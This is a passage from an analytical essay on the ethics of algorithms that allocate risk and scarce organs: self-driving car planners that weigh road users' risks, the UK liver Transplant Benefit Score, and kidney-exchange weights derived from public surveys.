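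The discount gives less weight to risks faced by people who are responsible for the danger. Each road user gets a responsibility score of at least 0 and below 1, and the planner disregards that share of their risk in the first term. People who break traffic rules get a higher score, and so do drivers who could rear-end the car ahead. Motorists always get a small score because their vehicles are heavy. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the discount will discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of automated cars just because they know the cars will stop.

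The printed formula has a problem because it averages the risks but only adds up the discounts. With six road users, someone with a score of 0.5 would add a sixth of their risk to the cost but subtract half of it, so endangering them would lower the total. Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner never tries to endanger anyone without some benefit, so they presumably meant to average the discounts too.

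### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They gave all the principles equal weight and compared the planner with a selfish planner, which minimised the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

Most of the risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car's own risk was about the same with their planner as with the selfish one, but the risk to other people was lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. This is encouraging, but a program designed to minimise risk should do well on a measure of risk.

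The simulated crashes, a somewhat more independent test, gave weaker support. The total harm to people outside the car was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The other road users followed fixed routes whatever the car did, so the researchers left the responsibility discount out of the test. TUM (2023) announced plans to test the software on public streets with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

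Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same harm formula and the first three terms of the risk cost to train a program by trial and error. It trained on traffic that the robotaxi company Waymo had recorded in six US cities. Dangerous moments were so rare that the program learned little from them, so Li and Okhrin had it revisit the most informative ones more often. This partly answers Roff's worry about practice, though not her worry about right answers. They report that the program created less risk than the programs they compared it with and drove no worse. However, it was given the actual later movements of pedestrians and cyclists, with some random error added, whereas a car on a real street would have to predict them.

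In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that the TUM planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car's sensors may show that it has enough room to cut in from another driver's blind spot, but the other driver doesn't know that. Their planner also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do. They tested it in 683 simulated scenarios, mostly at T-junctions. When the car minimised everyone's risk instead of only its own, its risk rose by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent, and the risk to each of the others fell by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The car did worst overall when it minimised only other people's risk, because it put itself in a lot of danger for little extra benefit to them.

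These results suggest that a car can make others noticeably safer while slightly increasing the risk to its passengers. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and those drivers didn't react to the car.

### One cyclist or five pedestrians

Choosing between other people's risks is harder. Tolksdorf and colleagues report that Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, objected that the TUM planner takes some of its principles out of context and that the principles can conflict.

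Suppose a car can take one of two paths. Path A puts a 1 per cent risk of death on one cyclist, and path B puts a 0.3 per cent risk on each of five pedestrians. Any collision would be fatal, the car's passenger is safe either way, and both paths are equally fast and comfortable.

| Measure | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 1% | 1.5% | A |
| Highest individual risk | 1% | 0.3% | B |
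| Average difference between two people | 0.33% | 0.1% | B |
| Greatest possible harm | 1 | 1 | Neither |

A simple program might use only the first two measures. If each gets half the weight, path A scores 1 and path B scores 0.9, so the car endangers the pedestrians. If total risk gets 60 per cent of the weight, and the people, road and predictions stay the same, path A still scores 1 but path B scores 1.02, so the car endangers the cyclist.

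The TUM planner chooses between the paths based on average risk and inequality. It doesn't use the highest individual risk, and its term for the worst off is the same for both paths because a crash would be equally bad on either. With equal weights, and leaving out the passenger, the total is 0.167 + 0.333 = 0.5 for path A and 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 for path B, so the planner picks B, which has the lower total. In 1,000 such encounters, choosing B would cause 15 deaths on average, compared with 10 for A. The planner switches to A if average risk counts more than 2.8 times as much as inequality. If the cyclist has run a red light and gets a responsibility score of 0.5, that threshold drops to 1.4.

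The result can also depend on people who are in no danger. Suppose the car detects four more pedestrians at a bus stop well away from both paths. The planner averages over everyone it detects, so the costs become 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 for A and 0.15 + 0.167 = 0.317 for B. The weights are still equal, but the car now endangers the cyclist. It is hard to think of a moral reason why four people at a bus stop should change the result.

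A cap on individual risk could override all of this. If the maximum acceptable risk were 0.5 per cent, the car would reject path A and take B, whatever the weights. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner would take A, because it adds up risks and has no term for inequality.

### Who sets the weights

Tolksdorf and colleagues write that the responsibility for balancing safety, efficiency and ethics currently falls mainly on the car's designers. The designers' choices may reflect engineering as much as ethics. In Li and Okhrin's training scheme, for instance, the program gains 25 points for reaching its destination and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. Designers can set equal penalties for hitting a pedestrian and leaving the road without believing the two are equally bad, because the points are there to help the program learn. The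 points still affect how it drives, although a separate limit on risk also restrains it.

Geisslinger and colleagues want all road users to agree on the weights and the cap through a "social consensus", and don't claim that their own equal weights are right. They planned to study what users prefer, and suggest that countries, or even individuals, might want different settings. But they also point out that passengers have an incentive to pick a car that protects them at everyone else's expense. Letting owners choose would therefore be risky, and the cyclist in front of the car would have no say in the settings.

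Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how cars should distribute risk. Respondents' preferences were strikingly similar across cultures, and the vast majority in every country did not simply minimise the probability of an accident. This agreement helps a manufacturer that wants to sell the same program everywhere, but it doesn't show that the preferred distribution is right, any more than the Moral Machine's votes did.

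A legislature would have a better claim to decide, but section 1e gives no weights for risks. It also isn't obvious how legislators would debate whether average risk should count two or three times as much as inequality. They could more easily debate cases like the cyclist and the pedestrians, and require manufacturers to show what their cars would do in those cases.

Even weights set by a parliament would depend on other rules. Streetsblog USA reports that nearly a dozen US states let cyclists ride through a red light after slowing down and checking that it is safe. A planner that follows local traffic law could therefore give less weight to a cyclist's risk on one side of a state border than on the other, even if the cyclist rides the same way on both.

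### Do risks replace lives?

Geisslinger and colleagues write that thinking about risk replaces questionable life-and-death decisions with the question of who is put at what risk. This view has some merit because risk, unlike death, can be divided between six people, and slowing down may reduce it for all of them. A rule that imposes small risks can also be in everyone's interest in advance, as the German Ethics Commission argued.

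But the formula still compares lives. If the risks in the example rise to 100 per cent, path A is certain to kill the cyclist and path B is certain to kill all five pedestrians. Both paths then exceed any cap, so only the risk cost matters. The greatest harm is the same on both paths. So is the inequality, because in each case five of the fifteen possible pairs contain one person who dies and one who lives. But the average risk is one sixth on path A and five sixths on path B, so if average risk has any weight at all, the car takes path A and kills the cyclist.

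The planner's design therefore settles what the car would do in a trolley problem, even if the designers never intended that. The car would do the same thing whether the cyclist was already in its way or it had to swerve to hit him, because no term in the risk cost distinguishes the two cases. Foot and the German Ethics Commission both thought that this sort of distinction could matter.

Lowering the probability of death doesn't remove the comparison between lives either. A manufacturer that programs its whole fleet to take path A can expect some cyclists to die. If one does, the manufacturer can't honestly tell his family that nobody weighed his life against the pedestrians'. It can say that he had a 99 per cent chance of surviving, and perhaps that the same program had made his earlier journeys safer.

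## The British liver scheme and a verdict built on predicted survival

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs in the United Kingdom, also bases its decisions on predicted risks, but it compares identified people. Until March 2018, it offered each donated liver first to the local transplant centre, which gave it to the sickest suitable patient on its own list. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this arrangement for many livers. A program now ranks patients across the country by a Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer each would live with the liver on offer.

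### How the score works

The score applies only after a liver has been offered to more urgent groups. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a liver from a brain-dead donor goes first to "super-urgent" patients, who won't live long without a transplant. Patients with hepatoblastoma, a rare liver cancer, come next, followed by small groups such as people who also need a heart or lungs. The score then ranks most other adults. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to a transplant centre, which chooses the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. About 2,400 of them followed an offer to a patient ranked by the score.

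For each patient, one statistical model predicts survival without a transplant and another predicts survival with this particular liver. Both look five years ahead, as NHS Blood and Transplant explains in a paper on updating the models. The score is

expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant.

"Expected" means the average for similar patients, with survival beyond five years counted as five, so neither term can exceed five years. If half of these patients would die after exactly one year and the other half would live past five, the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 years.

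The models use 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, several blood test results and the year of joining the list, with four extra items for liver cancer, such as the size and number of tumours. The donor facts include age, diabetes and cause of death. The top-ranked patient gets the offer. The surgeon may turn it down but may not give the liver to someone else on her list.

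About one liver in ten bypasses this ranking. Some patients need a transplant because of symptoms such as unbearable itching, and a score based on survival would probably put them near the bottom. They have a separate list, ordered by waiting time, and the program randomly chooses which list gets each liver. The separate list has a 10 per cent chance, based on its share of new registrations, and it got 491 of 4,910 livers. This is a weighted lottery like the one philosophers proposed for Foot's drug, except that the losing side gets another draw when the next liver arrives.

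### Who chose the aim

A working group began comparing ways to offer livers in November 2013. Its brief was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient registers. Whoever wrote that brief had already made part of the moral decision by counting deaths and length of life but not how ill people feel while they wait.

The main candidates were need, utility and benefit. Ranking by need puts first the patient who would die soonest without a transplant. Ranking by utility favours the patient who would live longest with one, and ranking by benefit uses the difference between the two. They can pick three different people, as in this invented example:

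| Patient | Years alive out of the next five, without a transplant | With this liver | Gain | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young patient | 4 | 5 | 1 | Utility |
| Older patient | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | Benefit |
| Very ill patient | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Need |

Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* how the scheme's designers tested the candidate rules. They built the two survival models from registry data. Then, using a separate set of past registrations, they simulated who would have received each liver under each rule, and compared deaths on the list and years of life with what had actually happened. The benefit rule did best, and in November 2014 the working group recommended it to the Liver Advisory Group, the committee that wrote the policy. According to the policy, the principles were also discussed at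 annual meetings with patient groups.

The simulation was a good way to find out which rule best met the brief, but it couldn't show whether the brief was right. Someone who thinks the sickest patient should always come first would have no reason to change their mind after seeing the results.

### What five years leaves out

The scheme counts only the first five years of a patient's predicted survival. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission from seven patient organisations, says the designers had no longer-term data when they set up the scheme. This is a reasonable statistical justification, since nobody can estimate survival in year fifteen from patients followed for five. But the limit also gives full weight to each day of life in the first five years and none to any day after that, so a patient who would die the day after the limit gets the same credit as one who would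 live another forty years.

The effect is easy to see if the young and older patients from the table are compared over longer periods. These figures are also invented:

| Period counted | Young patient's gain in years | Older patient's gain in years | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 − 4 = 1 | 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 | Older |
| 10 years | 9.8 − 5.5 = 4.3 | 8 − 1.6 = 6.4 | Older |
| 20 years | 18.5 − 6 = 12.5 | 12 − 1.6 = 10.4 | Young |

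For the same patients and the same liver, the verdict changes at a time horizon somewhere between ten and twenty years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the service expects the scheme to increase the life-years gained from donated livers. But the program's objective function leaves out most of the years the young patient would gain, so it doesn't quite measure what the service says it wants.

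There is still a good argument for the short period. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, but a young patient who doesn't get this liver would probably get a later one. If the older patient gets this liver and the young one gets the next, both may live. If the young patient goes first, the older one may well die waiting. However, the argument depends on the young patient getting the next liver. New patients with higher scores keep joining the list, and they could outrank her each time until she is as ill as they are.

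If the scheme counted predicted survival over a whole lifetime, a 70-year-old would nearly always rank below an equally ill 30-year-old just because she is older. German lawmakers refused to let self-driving cars or intensive care doctors use age in this way. The older patient could also object that forecasts of the younger patient's survival into a fourth decade are little better than guesses. A statistician can say how reliable a forecast is at five or twenty years, but not how much a 70-year-old's next three years should count against a 30-year-old's next thirty.

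### Older and younger patients

The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. This doesn't prove that the scheme is unfair, since people who are less ill can wait longer. Finding out whether age itself matters requires comparing patients who are equally ill.

A 2024 modelling study, which the patient organisations quote, did this with records from the Scottish transplant unit and representative synthetic data. It compared patients aged 25 to 49 with patients aged 60 or over. The two groups had the same median score on the standard British measure of how severe liver disease is, but very different benefit scores:

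| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with one, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Some older patients could probably get a liver offer with disease too mild to meet the usual minimum for a transplant. Many younger patients needed very severe disease to score as highly. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which the study also examined, did not prioritise patients by age.

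In the table, the two groups differ by only 26 days after a transplant but by 598 days without one, so nearly all of the older group's advantage comes from the forecast for people who stay on the list. The five-year limit leaves out the main thing that could offset this advantage, the decades a younger patient may live after year five, but it doesn't create the advantage.

If equally ill older people die that much sooner without a transplant, the score should reflect that. The study suggests that the forecasts may be less accurate than they look, because of short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data. AI as Normal Technology's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes Palak Trivedi, a Birmingham liver specialist, who told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill. The modelling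 study supports the weaker claim that many younger patients have to be much sicker than older ones to get the same priority.

### A tumour that seemed to prolong life

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) studied the scheme's first three years, leaving out the months when the pandemic suspended it. They found that patients with liver cancer rarely got a liver through the score and were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to come off the list because they had died or become too ill (95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

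To find out why, the researchers added a tumour to simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This made an offer less likely, because the model predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer without a transplant. In the median case, a small tumour roughly doubled predicted survival, and even a large one multiplied it by about 1.5.

A possible explanation is that doctors had listed only cancer patients whose tumours were small or slow-growing, or had given them transplants before they got worse. The records would then show people with cancer doing well on the list, and a model trained on those records would associate cancer with longer survival, even though tumours don't protect people.

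This error is easier to deal with than the five-year limit. A doctor who favours the sickest patients and one who favours the longest survival can agree that the forecast is wrong, and better data could correct it, but no amount of data would settle how many years of survival to count.

The service had noticed problems before the letter appeared. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating Transplant Benefit Score Parameter Estimates*, a 2020 paper for its Liver Advisory Group, reports that the scheme's monitoring committee was worried about the number of offers to liver cancer patients, and that the models then in use dated from 2014. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score* reports that updating the models produced unexpected results, which led statisticians to examine the registration year they had used as a baseline. The advisory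 group agreed to replace that year with the years 2013 to 2016.

New estimates came into use on 4 October 2022, more than four years after the scheme began. The number of inputs has also fallen, from 28 at the time of the letter's analysis to 22. In April 2025, the patient organisations were still asking whether the adjustment for cancer patients had worked.

In May 2023, the service also set the weight for being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although this factor helped to predict survival. One reason to exclude such a factor is that doctors can change it by admitting a patient. A factor that predicts survival well may therefore be a bad criterion for allocating livers, so people have to decide which factors to use.

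The liver program also had an ordinary software fault in September 2019, when an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change that affected how many patients appeared in the ranking. The service removed the change after eight days.

### Did fewer people die?

Allen and colleagues, who include several of the scheme's designers, report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years. Survival from registration improved, and survival after transplants did not get worse. These reported results match what the designers had promised.

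Later results are less clear. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant found that under the scheme this figure ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year patients joined. About 950 adults joined in the year before the scheme started, so a fall from 10 to 6 per cent would spare almost 40 people a year, but the highest figure was slightly worse than before. The pandemic disrupted some of these years, and the number of available livers also changes, so comparing the figures before and after can't isolate the score's effect.

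Even if the score saves 40 people a year, it may do so by passing over someone who would have got a liver under the old rule and now dies waiting. No one can see this from a single match, and the families of the people it saved will never know that their relative was one of them.

The service told the BBC that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives. The patient organisations accept that fewer people have died while waiting. But a scheme can save more lives than its predecessor and still rank some patients too low, so this doesn't answer the objection of a 30-year-old who thinks the formula undervalues her.

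### What the patients asked for and what the review changed

In their submission, the seven organisations ask the service to give more weight to years of life beyond the five-year limit and to review how the score treats age. They also ask for independent experts to check the calculation and for the service to explain it, because patients can't tell how much each factor counts. AI as Normal Technology treats the hidden workings as less of a problem and describes how a patient named Meredith learned from an app how the score treated people like her. Such an app can show a patient that a different age would change her score, but it can't explain why the designers thought it should.

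Their other main request is for the formula to include quality of life. One patient waited more than three years and by the second year could do nothing but nap on the sofa. Another, who got a liver at 27, had secretly planned suicide if things got worse. The formula counts a year in that condition the same as a year in good health. If the service gave such a year less weight, some patients who are miserable but stable would move up the list, and someone closer to death would move down. The organisations acknowledge that quality of life is hard to measure across different diseases.

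The service began a formal review of the scheme, seeking views from patients, the public and medical staff. According to the British Liver Trust, the review was meant to decide whether to keep or change the scheme, and its recommendations would go to the service's medical director and senior managers. PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) invited patients and donors' families to hear the draft recommendations at webinars on 23 September 2025 and comment on them.

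Some of the recommendations concern people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts. In *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support endorses these recommendations and strongly agrees that the scheme needs to change. It says that PSC patients wait longer and that the score doesn't adequately reflect the burden of their disease.

The review was complete by December 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement it. Rowe co-wrote the letter about liver cancer, so a prominent critic of the score is now helping to change it. Late that year, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) said that its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and introduce any changes that the review required. The score remained in place, and in July 2026 the service still described it on its website as the basis of the scheme.

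The service has a better claim to legitimacy than the designers of a driving program. It is responsible for allocating organs, it publishes its policy and results, and it consulted patients. Its claim would be stronger if patients could see how each factor affects their place in the queue. The consultation also covered the principles only in general terms, and it isn't clear that anyone asked patients whether life after year five should count.

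### One liver for one patient or for two

Surgeons can give a whole liver to one adult, or they can sometimes divide it, giving the small left part to a child and the larger right part to an adult. This choice is much closer to Foot's drug example than the ranking is, because the same organ can help either one person or two, and the doctors don't harm anyone to get it.

The policy requires the service to consider splitting when a brain-dead donor

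- was under 45;
- weighed less than 90 kg or had a body mass index below 30;
- had results below set limits on two blood tests of the liver.

Until August 2025, the length of the donor's stay in intensive care also mattered. The service must offer every liver that meets the criteria for splitting, unless a super-urgent patient or someone who needs certain other organs with the liver is waiting. If the left part suits a child, the split must go ahead even if an adult needs the whole liver.

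The Liver Advisory Group has therefore decided in advance to favour the two over the one. If a whole liver gives one adult a 90 per cent chance of survival, and splitting it gives two other people an 80 per cent chance each, splitting raises the expected number of survivors from 0.9 to 1.6. It would still produce more expected survivors if each chance were only 46 per cent. Parfit would approve, while Taurek would ask why the adult should lose a 90 per cent chance because two other people could each use part of the liver.

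But the policy can put the child's needs ahead of saving more people. The centre treating the child, or in some cases a small adult, decides how much of the liver it needs, and may take more than the usual left part even if the remainder is then no use to the patient who was going to receive it. The two centres are supposed to discuss this, but the child's centre has the final say because its patient "has primacy". If the only aim were to save as many people as possible, the child's surgeons would sometimes have to manage with less.

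Most livers that meet the criteria stay whole. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Paediatric Offering Data* (2025) covers 1,013 eligible donors between April 2019 and September 2025. Surgeons transplanted livers from 864 of them and split 177 of these livers between two patients. They transplanted 533 whole into adults who needed only a liver, and cut down 67 for a single child, with no second recipient.

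The shortage of matching patients limits how many lives the rule can save, so we can't conclude that 533 more people could have been saved. The three centres that treat children registered only 545 children for a non-emergency transplant in the whole period. Of these, 357 received a liver from a deceased donor, 75 received one from a living donor, and 12 died on the list. Often there may have been no suitable child when a liver became available. Splitting might still have helped some children sooner, and small adults can also use the left part.

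### Would the public let AI decide?

The Transplant Benefit Score is a fairly simple statistical formula, and researchers have proposed more complex models to replace such scores. Most participants in a small British survey by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues would accept AI in liver allocation. They expected AI to be more consistent than humans (89 per cent) and less biased (82 per cent), but 73 per cent thought it would be less likely to take account of the details of a case, and 62 per cent agreed that it would dehumanise healthcare. People who felt strongly about dehumanisation were less willing to accept AI.

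When the survey's participants divided 100 points among the qualities they wanted in a decision-maker, they gave the most to accuracy and the least to empathy. Being able to understand the decision came fourth out of five, which seems to conflict with what the patient organisations asked for. This may be because the participants were not waiting for a liver. Someone who has been passed over several times has more reason to ask how the score works.

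Most participants wanted to give priority to younger patients and to those who would gain more years of life. The British score tends to favour older patients. Most participants also wanted to consider past and future drinking, but the score uses neither. A service that followed the survey would therefore have to change its aim, whether or not it used AI. Researchers have tried to derive priorities for kidneys from lay surveys, but this survey covered only which factors should count, not how much each should count.

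The survey asked how acceptable AI was without comparing it with a human committee, which the researchers think may have made the answers more favourable. About 73 per cent disagreed that AI would make them less likely to donate their own organs, but 10.5 per cent agreed. If a tenth of donors actually withdrew, fewer patients would get a liver, and even a much better way of ranking patients might not make up for the loss.

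The clearest result was that 87 per cent wanted a transplant committee to be able to overrule the AI. The British scheme allows this only in part. A surgeon can refuse a liver for the top-ranked patient, and the policy provides for exceptional cases, but a centre that thinks one of its patients scored too low can't simply give her a liver offered to someone else. This restriction stops doctors from redirecting livers to their own patients, which would bring back the local differences that the national list was meant to reduce. A committee that heard appeals from every centre would avoid some of those differences, but it would have to work fast because a centre has 45 minutes to answer an offer.

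## Kidney exchange with priorities learned from surveys

The livers in the British scheme come from people who have died, but a living person can usually donate one kidney and manage with the other. Many kidney patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but isn't a match. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the example of a husband who can't donate to his wife and a sister who can't donate to her brother. If the husband is a match for the brother and the sister is a match for the wife, both patients can have a transplant.

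Larger swaps work as a cycle, in which each donor gives a kidney to the patient in the next pair and the last donor gives to the patient in the first. Surgeons have to do all the operations in a cycle at the same time, because a donor could otherwise back out once their own patient had a kidney. Exchanges therefore usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs. Some also run chains, which start with a donor who wants nothing in return.

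A pair can take part in only one cycle, so choosing one cycle often rules out others. There are soon too many combinations for people to compare, so exchanges in countries including the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use a program to compare them. It gives every possible transplant a weight and picks the combination with the highest total. If every weight is 1, it picks the combination with the most transplants.

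### Patient X and the cycle of three

This rule can set one patient against two, as Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, show with an example of four pairs:

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O |
| 2 | O | A |
| 3 | A | AB |
| X | O | AB |

An O donor can give to anyone, an A donor to patients with type A or AB, and an AB donor only to patients with AB. (Going by blood type alone, the patient in pair 1 could take her own donor's kidney, so suppose that something else, such as antibodies, prevents it.)

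X's donor can give only to patient 1, so X's one chance is a direct swap with pair 1, which makes two transplants. But pair 1's donor could instead give to patient 2, pair 2's donor to patient 3, and pair 3's donor to patient 1. This cycle makes three transplants, so the program chooses it and leaves X out.

Patient 1 gets a kidney either way, so the choice is between X and the patients in pairs 2 and 3. This is close to Foot's drug case, with two people in place of the five. X might be a 30-year-old with small children, and the other two might be 70. Freedman and colleagues note that someone could argue for saving X on such grounds. They decided, without asking the public, that their program would always choose the cycle, whatever the patients were like.

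Their rule gives patients the best chance if they don't know in advance which pairs will be compatible. But patients know their blood types when they join. X needs an O kidney and offers an AB one, which few patients can use, so X will probably keep losing out, like Taurek's southern islanders. X is still better off than David, because most kidney patients can stay on dialysis while they wait, and a new pair may join the exchange tomorrow.

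Real exchanges don't always count every transplant equally. Freedman and colleagues say that committees often set the weights ad hoc, and that how they arrive at them is often unclear. In the United States, they say, the factors include which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient has ever donated an organ. If a committee gave X's transplant a weight of 3 and left the others at 1, the direct swap would total 4 and beat the cycle. The committee would have decided, perhaps without noticing, that X matters more than two other people combined.

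### From survey answers to weights

Freedman and colleagues wanted a more principled way to set the weights. They first asked 100 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, to name four features of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as a feature to consider and 10 times as one to ignore, partly because the instructions gave it as an example. Next came health problems that people see as within a patient's control, such as those caused by drinking, and then general health. Only 18 answers mentioned dependents, so the researchers left that feature out.

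They turned the top three features into two options each:

- the patient is 30 or 70 years old;
- before diagnosis, the patient had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day;
- the patient has no other major health problems or has skin cancer in remission.

This gives eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people saw every pair and chose which of the two patients should get a single kidney. They took seven minutes on average, which works out to at most 15 seconds per choice.

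The researchers then gave each kind of patient a score, chosen so that

probability of choosing A over B = score of A / (score of A + score of B)

fits the answers as closely as possible. This is the Bradley–Terry model, another way of writing the first formula for preference learning. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest score to 1.

| Age | Drinking | Other health problems | Score |
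|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

For example, the model gives a probability of 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60 per cent, that a person would choose the healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily over the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks.

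Using these scores directly as weights in the exchange program would give absurd results. The bottom seven scores add up to only 0.48, so a program that maximized the total score would give a kidney to one healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks rather than give kidneys to seven other people, one of each kind. Nobody in the survey expressed such a preference. A score of 1 against 0.236 means that about four people in five would choose the first patient over the second, not that her life is worth four times as much.

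Freedman and colleagues saw this problem and used the scores only to break ties, because they had asked people to choose between single patients, never between one patient and two. The program first counts every transplant as 1 and finds the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*. It then runs again and picks the combination with the highest total score among those with *Q* transplants. X therefore still loses to the cycle of three, but the scores could decide between X and another patient who needs the same kidney.

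### What tie-breaking changed

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times each with the original program and the new one. Every day some pairs joined the pool and others left, and half the matches fell through, as many do in practice. Both programs matched about 62 per cent of pairs overall. The original program matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate, but the new one matched the highest-scoring patients at nearly twice the rate of the lowest-scoring ones.

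So priorities can make a big difference even when they only break ties. Almost all of the difference fell on pairs with an O patient, an AB donor or both, which are the hardest to match. X belongs to this group. Other pairs did about equally well under either program because they seldom have to compete for a kidney.

When the researchers replaced the exact scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the results stayed almost the same. That is reassuring, because the method doesn't require anyone to know how much more a patient's age matters than her drinking. But the order has to be right, and patients with O blood have a lot to lose if it isn't.

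Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. Their participants may not be typical of the public, and no expert told them how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects. The researchers would want patients, donors, surgeons and policymakers to take part. The study does show that the technical steps work, as they claim.

### Different answers on different days

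The method also assumes that a person who chooses patient A today would choose her tomorrow. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by showing people pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared every time, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repetition harder to spot. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which showed the repeated pairs twice per session.

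One repeated pair in the second study was roughly as follows. Patient A has one elderly dependent, has waited five years, is underweight, and would gain 10 years of life and be able to work 20 hours a week. Patient B has no dependents, has waited three years, is obese, and would gain 20 years of life and be able to work 40 hours a week. People chose A 53 per cent of the time.

On this pair and two other controversial ones, people gave their own more common answer 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Tossing a coin for all 20 showings would already score about 59 per cent on this measure. A person who picks A 86 per cent of the time and is asked twice will give two different answers 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 24 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any of the six pairs. But when nearly everybody agreed about who should get the kidney, individuals stuck to their answers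 more than 99 per cent of the time.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. They changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally, so they may not have minded who got the kidney. Boerstler and colleagues accept that such a person could have consistent values, but the choice would still matter a great deal to both patients.

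The researchers also trained a separate model on each session of each person's answers. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent. This comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so had far more data and less random error. Some of the disagreement also comes from the modelling. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, models trained on different sessions still agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs. The repeated questions are better evidence that people change their answers.

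This is less damaging than it looks for a survey like Freedman and colleagues'. If people waver at random, their errors will mostly cancel out across 289 participants, and asking once is enough to learn that most people favour the 30-year-old who rarely drinks over the 70-year-old who drinks heavily. Wavering is a bigger problem for the middle of the ranking and for models of a single person, which depend most on close calls because easy cases reveal little about how someone trades one feature against another. Some researchers use active learning, in which the program picks the next question it would learn most from. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the value of this technique depends on how much people's answers vary.

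Some changes in people's answers aren't random. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, researchers discussed kidney cases with 20 Americans, four of whom changed their minds along the way. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then began to wonder whether they were a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. This person had thought of a new reason, so it would be a mistake to average the earlier and later views as if one were an accidental click, but a program that only records clicks can't distinguish the two.

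It doesn't show why people care about a feature either. Most interviewees thought that time on the waiting list mattered, but some took it as a sign of urgency, some took it as a sign of how long the patient had suffered, and others thought that people should take turns. They might all choose the same patient in one case but disagree in another, where a patient who had waited only a short time was close to death. Some also gave a feature more or less weight depending on the rest of the case. For two of them, dependent children counted only if the children, or the patient, were young, which a weighted sum with one fixed weight for dependents can't represent.

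### When people would toss a coin

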